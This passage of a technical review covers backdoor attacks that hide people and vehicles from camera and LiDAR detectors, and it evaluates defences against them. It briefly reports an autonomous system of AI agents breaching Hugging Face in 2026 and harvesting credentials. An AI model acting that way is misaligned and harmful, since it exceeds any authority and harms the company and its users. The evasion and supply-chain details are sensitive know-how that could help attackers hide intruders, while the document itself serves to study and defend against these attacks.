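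$$R\approx\frac{\rho}{\pi}\left(A+\frac{4B}{3\pi}\right)$$

The constant $\rho$ describes how much light the material scatters, and $A$ and $B$ depend on its roughness. The researchers also put fewer points on the plate when the car is farther away, as a real sensor would.

They trained the detectors on KITTI with 15% of the scans poisoned, then tested them on about 500 of their own recordings, made with a real plate at various distances and angles. When they deleted the poisoned cars' boxes from the training labels, VoxelNet missed 95.3% of cars with the plate. This is the strongest recent result for hiding a vehicle from LiDAR.

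Most of their other tests measure a backdoor that shrinks the car's box. In those tests, titanium dioxide scored 96%, copper 78% and aluminium 37%, while paper signs that looked much the same scored 46% to 51%. The material clearly mattered, though aluminium did worse than paper. When the researchers applied the method of Zhang and colleagues to the small plate, it scored only 34% to 43% at shrinking boxes, so the earlier success with bags and balls may depend on the size of those objects.

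There is less work on hiding pedestrians. Parsons and Li attached a cluster of 250 points to cars in the training scans and left all annotations correct, so the detector learned to treat the cluster as part of a car. When they added the cluster to pedestrians and cyclists, PointPillars labelled 73% of them as cars, with only 0.5% of the training data poisoned. Sometimes the detector missed the person entirely. The tests, from June 2026, were digital, and Parsons and Li leave open whether the attack would work with a real object.

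### One model for camera and LiDAR

Many driving systems combine camera and LiDAR data in a single model. MVX-Net, a fusion model from 2019, projects each LiDAR point onto the camera image and adds the image features at that spot to the point. Only image areas where laser points land affect the result, so a small sticker may contribute just a few scattered pixels, and different ones each time.

Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BadFusion*, tested whether this protects the model. They placed a 15-by-15-pixel square in the camera images and left the LiDAR data unchanged. Their attack puts the square where the laser points on the car are densest and uses a single colour, so it doesn't matter which pixels the model picks up. The table compares it with two older camera attacks. All three attacks were trained to shrink the car's box and tested digitally on KITTI.

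| Fusion model | Chan and colleagues' attack | Luo and colleagues' attack | BadFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVX-Net (2019) | 39.3% | 46.7% | 95.3% |
| EPNet (2020) | 5.9% | 92.0% | 92.4% |
| Focals Conv-F (2022) | 6.9% | 7.9% | 90.5% |

Fusion stopped most of the attacks that hadn't been designed for it, but Luo and colleagues' attack worked on EPNet, which uses more continuous image features. On MVX-Net, the two older attacks also reduced mAP on clean data from 93.8 to 36.1 in one case and 65.0 in the other, so a buyer would have noticed them.

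BadFusion also made cars disappear from MVX-Net's detections. The researchers moved the boxes in the poisoned annotations away from the cars, and the model then missed 89.9% or 94.7% of cars with the trigger, depending on the direction of the move. The LiDAR data still showed all of these cars, so a model that learns from both sensors together can learn to ignore good LiDAR data when the trigger appears in the camera image.

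The researchers moved the boxes because they thought deleting them wouldn't work, arguing that a missing box doesn't enter the loss. This is doubtful, since training normally treats a region without a box as background. Zhang and colleagues had already hidden cars from LiDAR detectors by deleting boxes, and *MOBA*, by largely the same team as BadFusion, did so again.

An attacker can also poison the LiDAR data. *MOBA* poisoned only the LiDAR half of MVX-Net's training data, and the real plate then shrank cars' boxes with a success rate of 95.9%. For fusion models, the evidence that a camera trigger can make objects disappear therefore comes from edited images, while the test with real sensors shrank cars' boxes rather than removing them.

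### Two separate models

A second sensor offers better protection if it has its own model, trained on its own data. A clean LiDAR detector has never learned to respond to a sticker, so it should find the car that a poisoned camera detector misses. None of these studies tested this by running a poisoned detector beside a clean one on the same car. The inference is fairly safe for flat stickers, but less so for a large bag, which changes the car's shape.

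The benefit also depends on how the system combines the two results. Suppose the camera detector misses the triggered car 95% of the time, and the LiDAR detector independently misses 5% of cars for ordinary reasons. If the system reacts when either detector reports a car, it fails in

$$0.95\times0.05\approx 5\%$$

of cases. If it waits for both to agree, perhaps to avoid braking for false alarms, it fails in

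$$1-0.05\times0.95\approx 95\%$$

of cases, and the clean LiDAR detector gives no protection at all.

An attacker could also poison both models. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining an object on the roof for the LiDAR with a coloured sticker for the camera, but they didn't test this. A single object might sometimes trigger both backdoors. KITTI, for example, contains camera images and LiDAR scans of the same scenes, and a cargo bag is visible in both. If a dishonest supplier deletes the boxes around cars with such bags, and a company trains both detectors on these annotations, both could learn to miss the same cars.

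Sensors on other vehicles aren't guaranteed to provide an independent check either. Parsons and Li describe BadMDA, an attack on cars that share processed sensor data. A malicious car sends manipulated data while another car's model is adapting to new conditions, which teaches that model to miss objects.

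## What would evasion with such a backdoor take?

To evade a camera with an object-disappearance backdoor, an attacker must poison the detector before it goes into service, and the backdoor must survive any later changes to the detector. The trigger must then be visible whenever the detector could raise an alarm, and guards and other sensors must also miss the person or vehicle. If each of these four conditions had a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones held, all four would hold about 6% of the time. The real chances are unknown because researchers have mainly measured how well triggers work in footage.

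### Intruders, vehicles and people in uniform

Chan and colleagues list surveillance, traffic monitoring and autonomous driving among the applications at risk. An intruder in a trigger shirt might cross a yard without setting off the automatic alarm. A lorry with a trigger on its side might pass a traffic camera uncounted or reach a perimeter fence without raising an alert. A self-driving car might run over a pedestrian it failed to detect. In the version of this scenario that Ma and colleagues describe, the trigger is a company uniform.

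The intruder and the lorry driver know about the trigger and can try to keep it in view. The people in uniform are victims who don't know about it, so they turn away, carry boxes and walk in front of one another as usual, and the attacker may be nowhere near.

The intruder also has to stay undetected the whole time. An attacker who targets a uniform needs the detector to fail only once at a dangerous moment, and gets many chances because employees wear the uniform every day. That daily use could also expose the backdoor if an engineer noticed that the car kept missing people in the same uniform.

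### How the poison could get in

Most of this research assumes that an attacker can plant the backdoor through bought data, outsourced training or downloaded models, and Ma and colleagues don't measure how often buyers check the annotations they receive.

In their own project, one student drew the boxes, a second reviewed them, and the two settled any disagreement together. They knew in advance how many people were in each scene, and they describe errors as exceedingly rare. A data supplier with the same routine would probably catch a single employee who left out boxes, since the people in the trigger shirt are large and easy to see. The routine would not help against a dishonest supplier, because the supplier also chooses the reviewer.

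An attacker who posts a poisoned copy of a public dataset needs someone to train on it. Developers can get a well-known dataset such as COCO from the official source, so the attacker may be more likely to succeed with a small, specialised dataset that has no established alternative.

Firmer evidence shows that attackers can reach the software around detectors. In December 2024, someone tampered with Ultralytics, a widely used Python package for YOLO detectors. PyPI, the index that distributes the package, reports in *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) that the attacker first targeted a cache used in the automated build process and later used an old access token that nobody had revoked. Four releases contained malicious code. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) report in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* that these releases were available for more than 12 hours.

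The code ran when a user loaded a YOLO model, but it mined cryptocurrency rather than hiding anyone. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), a vulnerability database entry, notes that the code was missing from the public repository, so reading the source there would not have revealed it. The incident shows that an outsider can get unwanted code onto the computers where people train and run detectors. Installing a working disappearance backdoor this way would take more preparation, and the changed model would have to stay in use after the owner removed the bad release.

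In July 2026, an autonomous system of AI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for download. The system used a malicious dataset to run code on the company's servers, then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The company had verified that its published software packages were clean, but was still assessing the effects on customer data.

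An attacker can share a poisoned model without breaking into any system, by uploading it under their own name. The difficulty is getting the right company to choose it. Someone who wants to enter a particular warehouse has little influence over which detector the warehouse's camera supplier downloads.

### Later training and smaller models

A backdoor can survive further training, though it may get weaker, as the T-shirt backdoor in CenterNet did. Discarding the model and training a new one from scratch removes a backdoor that came from a poisoned model file. If the backdoor came from poisoned images that are still in the company's archive, every new detector trained on that archive can learn it again. But if the company switches to another type of detector, the same images may no longer be enough to implant the backdoor, as with Faster R-CNN.

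Companies also compress detectors to run on a camera or a car's computer, for example by storing the weights with fewer digits. Ma and colleagues didn't test how this affects the backdoor. Coarser weights might weaken the detector's response to the trigger, or might instead make it less able to tell the trigger from similar clothes.

### When the detector sees the person before the trigger

The trigger has to be recognisable as soon as the detector could find the person, which is harder at a distance. In the earlier example of a 60-degree camera, the bear is fewer than four pixels wide at 20 metres, but a person 1.7 metres tall is still about 31 pixels high. So the detector may report someone walking towards the camera well before the bear is clear enough to suppress the box.

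The detector finds people in the blue shirt when it sees them from behind, so a camera that misses the wearer on the way in may detect them on the way out. If two cameras cover the same gate from opposite sides, one of them will usually see the wearer's back.

Tests on cars show how much an early detection can matter. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) used adversarial patches, not backdoors, to try to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from four commercial car models. They tested 30 combinations of sign, car, attack method and the public detector used to design the patch. Two worked every time and the other 28 had no effect, a success rate of 6.7%. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average of 51.6%.

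Wang and colleagues think one reason may be that once a car detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it has passed the sign. An attack therefore fails if the car detects the sign even once. Some attacks had success rates of roughly 50% to 90% by the usual measures, but these fell to 6.6% or less when Wang and colleagues took the stored detections into account, even if the attacker knew the detector.

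A backdoor triggered by a small sticker on a sign would face the same difficulty, because the car might detect the sign before the sticker is visible. The result applies less directly to people and vehicles, because they move and their stored positions soon go out of date.

Attackers can also plan for the whole driving system. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) criticised earlier work for testing only the detector, and introduced an attack designed around how a car approaches and brakes. The attack raised the rate of traffic violations by around 70%. But Wang and colleagues list it among the attacks that nobody has shown to transfer to other detectors in the physical world.

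### From missed frames to alarms

An average success rate per frame doesn't say how long someone can stay unseen. YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, missed the wearer of the bear shirt in 97.88% of frames on average. Suppose an alarm goes off at the first detection and errors in different frames are independent. If the system checks $r$ frames per second, the chance of staying unseen for $T$ seconds is

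$$0.9788^{\,rT}$$

| Time in view | 10 frames per second | 30 frames per second | 60 frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 81% | 53% | 28% |
| 5 seconds | 34% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 10 seconds | 12% | 0.2% | 0.0003% |

Ma and colleagues filmed at 60 frames per second. At that speed, a success rate of almost 98% per frame would give the wearer only a 28% chance of going undetected for one second.

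The clips show that the errors aren't independent. In 11 of the 16 clips with the bear in view, YOLOv3 missed the wearer in every frame. These clips last 8 to 14 seconds. If the errors were independent, the chance of missing the wearer in every frame of even the shortest of these clips would be about one in 29,000.

The detections that did occur were clustered, which the average of 97.88% does not show. Multiplying each clip's length by its detection rate gives about 160 detections, nearly three quarters of them in two indoor clips where the wearer turns around. An intruder who kept facing the camera might therefore go unseen for the whole walk, but turning at the wrong moment might lead to dozens of detections within a few seconds.

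Some of the frames that Ma and colleagues count as successes may contain a misplaced "person" box. An alarm that reacts to any such box would still go off, so the shirt may protect its wearer somewhat less well than the figures suggest.

### How tracking changes the result

Many systems act on the output of a tracker, software that links each object's detections from frame to frame, rather than on single detections. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gives recommended settings for video at 30 frames per second. The tracker begins to follow an object after six detections in a row and drops it after 60 frames, or two seconds, without one. While detections are missing, it estimates the object's position from its previous speed and direction.

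These rules help someone the tracker has never picked up. If YOLOv3 detected the wearer independently in 2.12% of frames, the chance of detecting them in six given consecutive frames would be $0.0212^6$, or about one in eleven billion. The tracker would discard the scattered detections as false alarms, but a cluster of detections while the wearer turns could still start a track.

Hiding is harder for someone the tracker is already following, because the detector must miss them in 60 frames in a row. Jia and colleagues translate this into a success rate of more than 98%, and wrote in 2019 that no existing attack on detectors came close to it. The bear shirt met the requirement in the 11 clips without a single detection, so their objection to the adversarial patches of that time applies less to a backdoor. Jia and colleagues also note that real systems often drop a track sooner, which would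 help the person hiding.

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) argue that researchers should test surveillance attacks over time, not frame by frame, because hiding someone in one frame may achieve little if the tracker picks them up again under the same identity.

A tracker can also make a gap longer. *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, an April 2026 paper, studies trackers that carry information about each object from one frame to the next. In one digital example, an attack on a single frame made the tracker lose every pedestrian, and it began to follow people again only 15 frames later, although all those frames were clean. That attack overloads the tracker with false objects, which a disappearance backdoor doesn't do. Attackers can also put a backdoor in the tracker itself. In *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking*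 (2022), showing the trigger on an object in one or a few frames was enough for the object to escape a type of tracker that follows a single target.

### Guards, thermal cameras and recordings

A backdoor changes the detector's output but not the picture, so a guard watching the live video can still see the intruder in the blue shirt. The attack works only where people rely on the detector to alert them when they should look, which is a common reason to install one. Ma and colleagues didn't test how often a guard would notice the wearer without an alarm.

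A second sensor also makes evasion harder. Dela Cruz and colleagues note that many low-light systems combine ordinary and thermal cameras, and suggest treating a disagreement between the two as a warning. A thermal camera with its own clean detector should find the wearer, provided the system acts on that detector's output.

The recording may also expose the attacker afterwards. If something is stolen, investigators can watch the video, see a person whom the system never reported, and run another detector on the same frames. The owner could then stop using the poisoned detector. This check fails if the camera records only when the detector finds someone, because there may be no video of the intruder.

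### Documented cases

Ma and colleagues describe no case of anyone using a disappearance backdoor against a deployed system. Their uniform example is hypothetical, and they tested only detectors they had poisoned themselves. The Ultralytics tampering and the Hugging Face breach were real, but neither is known to have made a detector miss anyone.

This is weak evidence that nobody has tried it. Ma and colleagues were testing an attack, not looking for incidents, and a successful attack would leave little to find. The detector would produce no box, the system would raise no alarm, and an operator who later noticed the missing detection might mistake it for an ordinary miss. The owner would have to test the detector with the shirt that triggers the backdoor to discover the cause.

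### Cheaper ways to hide

A backdoor requires much more than a $3.50 shirt. Ma and colleagues needed volunteers, several locations and 552 hand-annotated images. At two minutes per image, annotation alone would take about 18 hours. They call the work time- and labour-intensive, although part of it went into the test videos. The attacker also needs access to the training data or the model, perhaps months before wearing the shirt.

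| Method | Preparation | Access before the attack | Effect if it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a trigger shirt | Hundreds of annotated images, and an ordinary shirt | Training data or the model | The detector misses anyone in the shirt |
| Adversarial clothing | A computed pattern and a custom print | None to the system itself, but a detector to optimise against | The detector misses the wearer |
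| Ordinary disguise | Clothes, a mask or a hat | None | The detector finds a person, but nobody can identify them |

Adversarial clothing mostly takes computation to make, and how much is hard to know in advance. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) notes that researchers usually judge the difficulty of making a person vanish only after the attack, for instance by counting optimisation steps or queries to the detector. The bigger risk for the attacker is that the pattern fails on an unknown system, as 28 of the 30 combinations did on commercial cars. Newer prints, such as those from *AdvTiles*, transfer much better between public detectors, but those tests didn't include commercial products.

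For a single break-in, a disguise will often be enough. It doesn't prevent an alarm, but many intruders care more about whether anyone can recognise them later, and in a busy building, detecting one more visitor is no cause for an alarm. Someone who has to avoid the alarm could try adversarial clothing, which doesn't require tampering with the supply chain.

A backdoor makes more sense for someone who already has access, such as a data supplier or a training contractor, and wants to evade detection repeatedly. If many sites install the same poisoned detector, the same shirt could hide its wearer at all of them. A backdoor also suits an attacker who wants to harm the people it hides, because the trigger can be a uniform they already wear.

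## Can hiding backdoors be found, removed or blocked?

Defences can find or weaken some object-disappearance backdoors, but none reliably brings back everyone the trigger hides. *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent results on individual people, using a method that repairs each image before taking the final detections. This reduced the share of people hidden by the trigger from between 69% and 99.9%, depending on the detector and dataset, to between 19% and 28%. The method took about 15 seconds per image. It was tested on a trigger pasted into the image files, so it is unclear how well it would work when someone wears the trigger on a real T-shirt.

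An owner who has the training images can check them for missing boxes. Most defences tested on detectors are for people who have only the finished detector or want to protect one already running.

### Nothing in the output to examine

A defence can test whether a box or label in the output is genuine, which can expose a backdoor that adds a false person or changes a label. But when a backdoor hides a person, the output for that part of the image is the same as for an empty pavement. The owner then needs other evidence that a person is there, such as data from a second sensor or an altered copy of the image in which the detector finds the person.

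When the trigger was a chessboard pattern, the *ODPure* defence reduced the success rate of false-object attacks to zero and that of mislabelling attacks to between 1.5% and 17.4%, but disappearance attacks still succeeded 18.9% to 28.0% of the time. Disappearance attacks are harder to stop because the defence has to make the detector produce a box that the attacker trained it not to produce, whereas it can stop a false-object attack just by discarding a box.

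Sometimes a poisoned detector still produces a box for the hidden person, but with a low confidence score, as in the 2022 tests by Chan and colleagues. An owner could look for these boxes by lowering the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.05, but many regions without a person would pass too. An attacker who controls the training can also push the scores lower, as BadDet+ does.

### Searching for the trigger

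Before installing a detector, a buyer can search for a pattern that makes people vanish. This is much like designing an adversarial patch, except that the defender does it. A generic version of the search is

$$\min_{m,\delta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s\big((1-m)\otimes x_i+m\otimes\delta\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are clean pictures of people, $\delta$ is the candidate pattern and $m$ is a mask that sets where the pattern goes. The function $s$ gives the highest "person" score, and the last term favours small patterns. If a very small pattern makes people disappear from most of the pictures, the detector is suspect.

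Adversarial patches can hide people from clean detectors too, so finding a pattern that hides them doesn't prove the detector has a backdoor. The buyer has to judge whether the pattern is smaller or more effective than expected for a clean detector. The search can also miss a real trigger, because there are so many possible shapes, sizes, colours and positions.

Django (2023) and ODSCAN (2024) are search methods designed for object detectors. ODSCAN narrows the search by assuming that the trigger is confined to one spot and changes one particular class into another. A backdoor that hides only people could fit this assumption if "background" counts as the second class, but one that hides objects of every class doesn't fit.

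In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ODSCAN on 288 detectors, 216 of which had backdoors. ODSCAN classified all 288 as clean, including 72 with Blinding, the backdoor that makes every object in the scene disappear at once.

This test put ODSCAN at a disadvantage, because all the backdoors in it affected the whole scene. Wang and colleagues also point out that ODSCAN looks only for patches of one solid colour, so it can't reconstruct a chessboard pattern. Allowing it 100 optimisation steps instead of 30 made no difference.

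Their second test included the disappearance attack by Chan and colleagues, which hides objects of a chosen class. Here they measured the AUROC, the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen backdoored detector a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and ODSCAN averaged 0.58. That average covers 18 combinations of attack and detector, and probably only four of them hid a chosen class, so ODSCAN's result for disappearance alone could be quite different.

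### Counting predictions on clean images

Wang and colleagues propose DistScan, a method that doesn't need to find the trigger. It runs the detector only on clean images, where nobody is hidden, and checks how often each class appears among the raw predictions, before non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes overlapping boxes.

A clean detector's raw predictions should roughly follow the class frequencies in its training data. If 50% of the annotated objects were people, about half of the predictions should be "person". Wang and colleagues found that a backdoor disturbs this balance even when no trigger is present. Disappearance backdoors reduced predictions of the class they were meant to hide.

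DistScan keeps all predictions that score at least 0.0005 and computes the share $B_c$ that belongs to each class $c$. It then compares these shares with the shares $R_c$ in the training data, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS}=\frac12\sum_c B_c\ln\frac{B_c}{M_c}+\frac12\sum_c R_c\ln\frac{R_c}{M_c},\qquad M_c=\frac{B_c+R_c}{2}$$

The divergence is zero if the shares are identical. Suppose there are only two classes and half of the training objects are people. If 40% of the predictions are people, the divergence is 0.005, and if only 20% are, it is 0.051. DistScan flags the detector if the divergence exceeds a threshold.

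The main test of disappearance used Blinding. For each combination of detector and dataset, there were 18 backdoored and 18 clean detectors.

| Detector and dataset | Backdoored detectors found | Clean detectors flagged |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 (2020), VOC | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Faster R-CNN (2015), VOC | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| YOLOv5, COCO | 18 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 16 of 18 | 0 of 18 |

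These numbers are probably optimistic. Wang and colleagues chose each threshold to maximize accuracy on the detectors they were testing, although they also tried setting it from clean detectors alone. They excluded weaker attacks by keeping only backdoored detectors whose mAP fell below 5 when the trigger was present. Blinding also affects every class, so detection may be less accurate for an attack that affects only one, such as a shirt that hides its wearer.

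The evidence that DistScan detects single-class disappearance is less direct. In the second test, it had an average AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.58 for ODSCAN, and did best in all 18 combinations. So it can detect more than scene-wide attacks, but its average includes attacks that create false objects and change labels.

The false-alarm rate is hard to estimate from only 18 clean detectors. Even if the scan flags none of them, the true rate could be as high as 15% (at the 95% confidence level). The rate matters a great deal to someone who screens many downloaded models. Suppose one detector in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the scan catches it but also flags one in 18 clean detectors. In 1,000 detectors, it would flag about 57, of which about 56 would be clean.

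The method's accuracy also depends on its settings. For Faster R-CNN, it needs cropped pictures of single objects. When Wang and colleagues used random whole images instead, average accuracy on VOC fell from 96% to 68%. On COCO, raising the minimum score from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered average accuracy from 95% to 68%. A buyer with one suspect detector has no collection of known backdoors to tune these settings on.

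A carefully prepared shirt backdoor might barely change the class frequencies, since the bear-shirt detectors found ordinary people about as well as clean detectors did. A buyer also needs to know the true class frequencies. If these come from a dishonest supplier, the supplier can change them to match the detector's predictions.

### Training the backdoor away

The simplest way to try to remove a backdoor is fine-tuning, which means training the detector further on clean images. Dunnett and colleagues tested this in January 2026 on detectors with their BadDet+ backdoor, which hid between 84% and 98% of traffic signs before fine-tuning. They used 50 or 100 clean images of signs, about 2% or 4% of the clean training data, and repeated each test ten times with different randomly selected images.

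Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor, but the attack success rate stayed above 40% in most configurations, even when 100 images were used for fine-tuning. That rate might be too low for an intruder who has to stay hidden for several seconds. Missing two in five signs would still be a serious problem for a car, although these tests used single photographs and a moving car gets several chances to detect each sign.

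They also tried a variant called sharpness-aware minimisation. Ordinary fine-tuning looks for weights $\theta$ that give a low loss. This variant also requires the loss to stay low when the weights change slightly:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\ L(\theta+\epsilon)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the change to the weights and $\rho$ is its largest allowed size. The search might move the detector away from weights the backdoor depends on, but in these tests most disappearance backdoors again kept a success rate above 40%.

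Training a detector further on more clean images may not remove a backdoor, because none of those images shows the trigger. The disappearance backdoors that Chan and colleagues built in 2022 survived further training on a whole public dataset.

An owner who has discovered the trigger is in a much better position. Suppose the detector gives a person in the trigger shirt a confidence of 0.05, and the owner adds a picture of that person with a correct box. The gradient on the person's logit is then

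$$p-u=0.05-1=-0.95$$

When a picture of someone wearing the trigger shirt is correctly annotated, training pushes the person's score up almost as hard as it can. By comparison, the gradient for an ordinary person detected with a confidence of 0.9 is only −0.1. A modest number of such pictures might therefore undo the backdoor, which was itself created with a modest number of poisoned ones. Dunnett and colleagues didn't include such pictures in their fine-tuning tests, because a defender normally doesn't know the trigger.

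Module inconsistency analysis, from *Towards Robust Object Detection* (2024), is a method for finding and removing backdoors in two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN. It compares the two stages. If the first keeps proposing regions as likely objects and the second keeps rejecting them, one of the stages may contain a backdoor. The method needs only clean data, but it doesn't work on one-stage detectors such as YOLO, which have no second stage to compare.

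Wang and colleagues tested how well the method finds Blinding in Faster R-CNN. It caught 14 of 18 backdoored detectors on VOC and 10 of 18 on COCO, without flagging any clean ones. They think it missed some because Blinding corrupts both outputs that it compares. They didn't test whether the method could remove the backdoors.

An attacker who controls the training could exploit the same weakness with a shirt. Ma and colleagues hid people from Faster R-CNN by changing the features that both stages share, so that a person in the trigger shirt looked like a blank patch. Both stages would then probably miss the person.

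### Testing the boxes that remain

Chan and colleagues proposed a defence, Detector Cleanse, along with their attacks in 2022. It checks each image while the detector is running. For every predicted box, it blends the picture inside the box with 100 crops of other objects, taken from clean images, and looks at how the detector's class probabilities change. It summarises them with the entropy

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

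which is low when one class dominates and high when the probabilities are spread evenly. With logarithms to base 2, a split of 90% to 10% between two classes has an entropy of 0.47, and an even split has an entropy of 1.

Detector Cleanse blends other image content into each box and flags the image if any box's average entropy is too far above or below normal. If a trigger makes the detector report a false person, the detector tends to keep reporting a person whatever is blended in, so the entropy is unusually low. A disappearance trigger should have the opposite effect because it cancels the person's features, which spreads out the probabilities and makes the entropy unusually high.

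This defence needs a box to blend, so it can work on a person only while some box remains. Chan and colleagues' attack often lowered a box's score without removing the box, which may be why the defence worked at all.

The method was tested on Faster R-CNN with 500 clean images and 500 images containing the trigger. The table reproduces the published results for disappearance. Its first column shows how far the entropy must be from normal for the method to raise an alarm.

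| Allowed distance | Accuracy | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 83.5% | 6.3% | 10.2% |
| 0.30 | 87.3% | 7.7% | 5.0% |
| 0.35 | 88.6% | 9.0% | 2.4% |

The three percentages in each row add up to 100, which would be correct only if both error rates are shares of all 1,000 images rather than of the 500 images of each kind. In that case, the error rate for each kind is twice the reported figure. At the widest setting, the method would miss 18% of the images with a trigger and flag 4.8% of the clean ones.

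Some of the misses are less serious than they sound. Chan and colleagues attribute them to triggers that failed to lower the person's score, so the detector may still have found that person. The false alarms would be a bigger problem for a camera. At ten frames per second, a 4.8% rate would flag more than 1,700 frames an hour, and the published 2.4% rate would still flag 864. Many of these frames would come in clusters, because neighbouring frames look alike.

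Testing 100 blends for every box also takes a lot of computation, since a scene with ten people needs 1,000 blends. But the older methods that Chan and colleagues adapted from image classification did worse. STRIP, which also measures entropy, missed at least 30% of each kind of attack at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Another method, one-pixel signature, correctly classified only 17 of 30 detectors as clean or backdoored, little better than guessing.

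TRACE, the defence introduced in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025), changes the background around an object and measures how much the detector's confidence score varies. According to Dunnett and colleagues, the score varies unusually little for an object with a trigger, because the detector responds to the trigger and is mostly unaffected by the background.

This makes sense for a false or mislabelled object, which has a score to measure. A hidden person has no box in the output. A defender who knew where to look could follow the raw score at the person's position, but if it stayed close to zero against every background, it would look the same as the score for a blank wall. Dunnett and colleagues left TRACE out of their comparison, so their tests don't show how well it would work against a strong disappearance attack.

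### Disturbing the trigger

A defence can also change the whole image in the hope that the trigger stops working and the model detects the person again. This doesn't require knowing where the missing person is.

JPEG compression takes the least computation of the ways to try to block a backdoor. It removes fine detail, so a backdoor that depends on that detail might fail. When Dunnett and colleagues tested it on the detectors FCOS (2019) and DINO (2022), no compression level greatly reduced the success of the BadDet+ attack without also causing a large drop in the detector's accuracy. Their trigger was a plain blue square, which has little fine detail for compression to remove.

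ObjectSeeker (2023) instead makes copies of the image with different parts masked, so that some of the masks cover the trigger. It also provides a certificate, a proof that a patch up to a given size can't hide certain objects. The method was designed against adversarial patches, but the same argument should in principle cover a patch that triggers a backdoor, since the argument doesn't depend on what the patch looks like or why the detector responds to it. A trigger shirt is harder to deal with, because a mask that hides all of it could leave too little of the person to detect.

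*ODPure* combines many kinds of disturbance. It needs no access to the detector's weights or training data, only the ability to submit images and read the results. For each image, it goes through three steps:

1. It makes 45 damaged copies, using 15 kinds of damage at three strengths. These include random noise, blur, artificial snow and JPEG compression.
2. An image-restoration model based on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, repairs each copy. It should restore ordinary objects but not the trigger, which the damage has broken up.
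3. The detector runs on all 45 repaired copies. The method groups boxes of the same class that are close together and keeps the most confident box from each group.

To decide whether two boxes $A$ and $B$ belong together, it adds a measure of how little they overlap to the distance $d$ between their centres, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$D(A,B)=1-\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)+d(A,B)$$

Boxes count as neighbours if $D$ is at most 0.5, so they have to share at least half of their combined area. A group needs about ten boxes to be accepted.

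Zeng and colleagues explain this rule mainly in terms of false objects. A false box that appears in only a few copies won't get ten votes, so the method discards it. But the rule also means that a hidden person must reappear in about ten of the 45 repaired copies to be recovered, so someone who reappears in only five stays hidden. A lower limit would probably recover more people but also let through more false boxes.

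The table shows the disappearance ASR before and after the defence for three digital triggers. The chessboard was 29 pixels wide and the other two were 15. The attacker had poisoned 20% of the training images.

| Detector and dataset | Chessboard | Pokéball | White square |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, VOC | 96.5% → 20.8% | 98.5% → 35.1% | 71.1% → 44.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 69.3% → 18.9% | 57.7% → 17.8% | 49.9% → 24.4% |
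| YOLOv5, COCO | 99.9% → 25.4% | 99.5% → 26.2% | 96.1% → 56.4% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 81.7% → 28.0% | 76.1% → 21.3% | 86.6% → 38.5% |

Zeng and colleagues included the white square to see what an attacker who knew about the defence might do. It has no texture for noise or blur to destroy, so the restoration model may treat what is left of it as part of the scene. On COCO, the square still hid more than half of the people from YOLOv5. Zeng and colleagues claim in the main text that the defence reduces the success of such triggers by more than 60%, but in their results the largest relative reduction for the white square is 56%, and it is only 38% for YOLOv5 on VOC.

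The defence hardly reduced overall detection accuracy. With the chessboard trigger, mAP fell by at most one point in one of the four cases and rose in the other three, perhaps because the restoration model also repaired ordinary flaws in the photographs.

Tests with parts of the method removed show that the repair step matters most. They used YOLOv5 and the chessboard.

| Version | ASR, VOC | ASR, COCO |
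|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.5% | 99.9% |
| Without repair | 88.2% | 94.5% |
| One repaired copy chosen at random | 47.7% | 38.4% |
| One kind of blur, with repair | 37.4% | 30.0% |
| Complete method | 20.8% | 25.4% |

Without the repair step, the damage stops the trigger in some copies but also makes the people in them harder to find, so few people get enough votes. On COCO, a single kind of blur with repair achieves much of the effect, and adding the remaining 44 copies lowers the ASR by less than five points. Using one blur might be reasonable for someone who can't run the full method, but an attacker who knew which blur the defender used could train the backdoor to survive it.

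The main obstacle is speed. The method takes about 15 seconds per image on an RTX 3090 graphics card, and the repair accounts for nearly all of that time. It would have to run 150 times faster to keep up with a camera at ten frames per second. Checking one frame per second from an hour of recorded video would take 15 hours. Zeng and colleagues suggest using it for safety audits and for checking images in the cloud, and expect faster image generators to reduce the delay.

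### Why a real shirt may be different

The tests of Detector Cleanse, DistScan, fine-tuning and *ODPure* all used digital triggers. Some of these defences rely on assumptions that fit a pasted patch better than they fit clothing worn as a trigger.

A search for a solid-coloured patch, for example, could find the blue of the bear shirt but not the bear. Blue alone usually didn't hide the wearer, so the detector would probably appear clean. The umbrella backdoor from *CIS-BA* would be even harder to find this way, because its trigger is the person's position relative to the umbrella, not a pattern on either.

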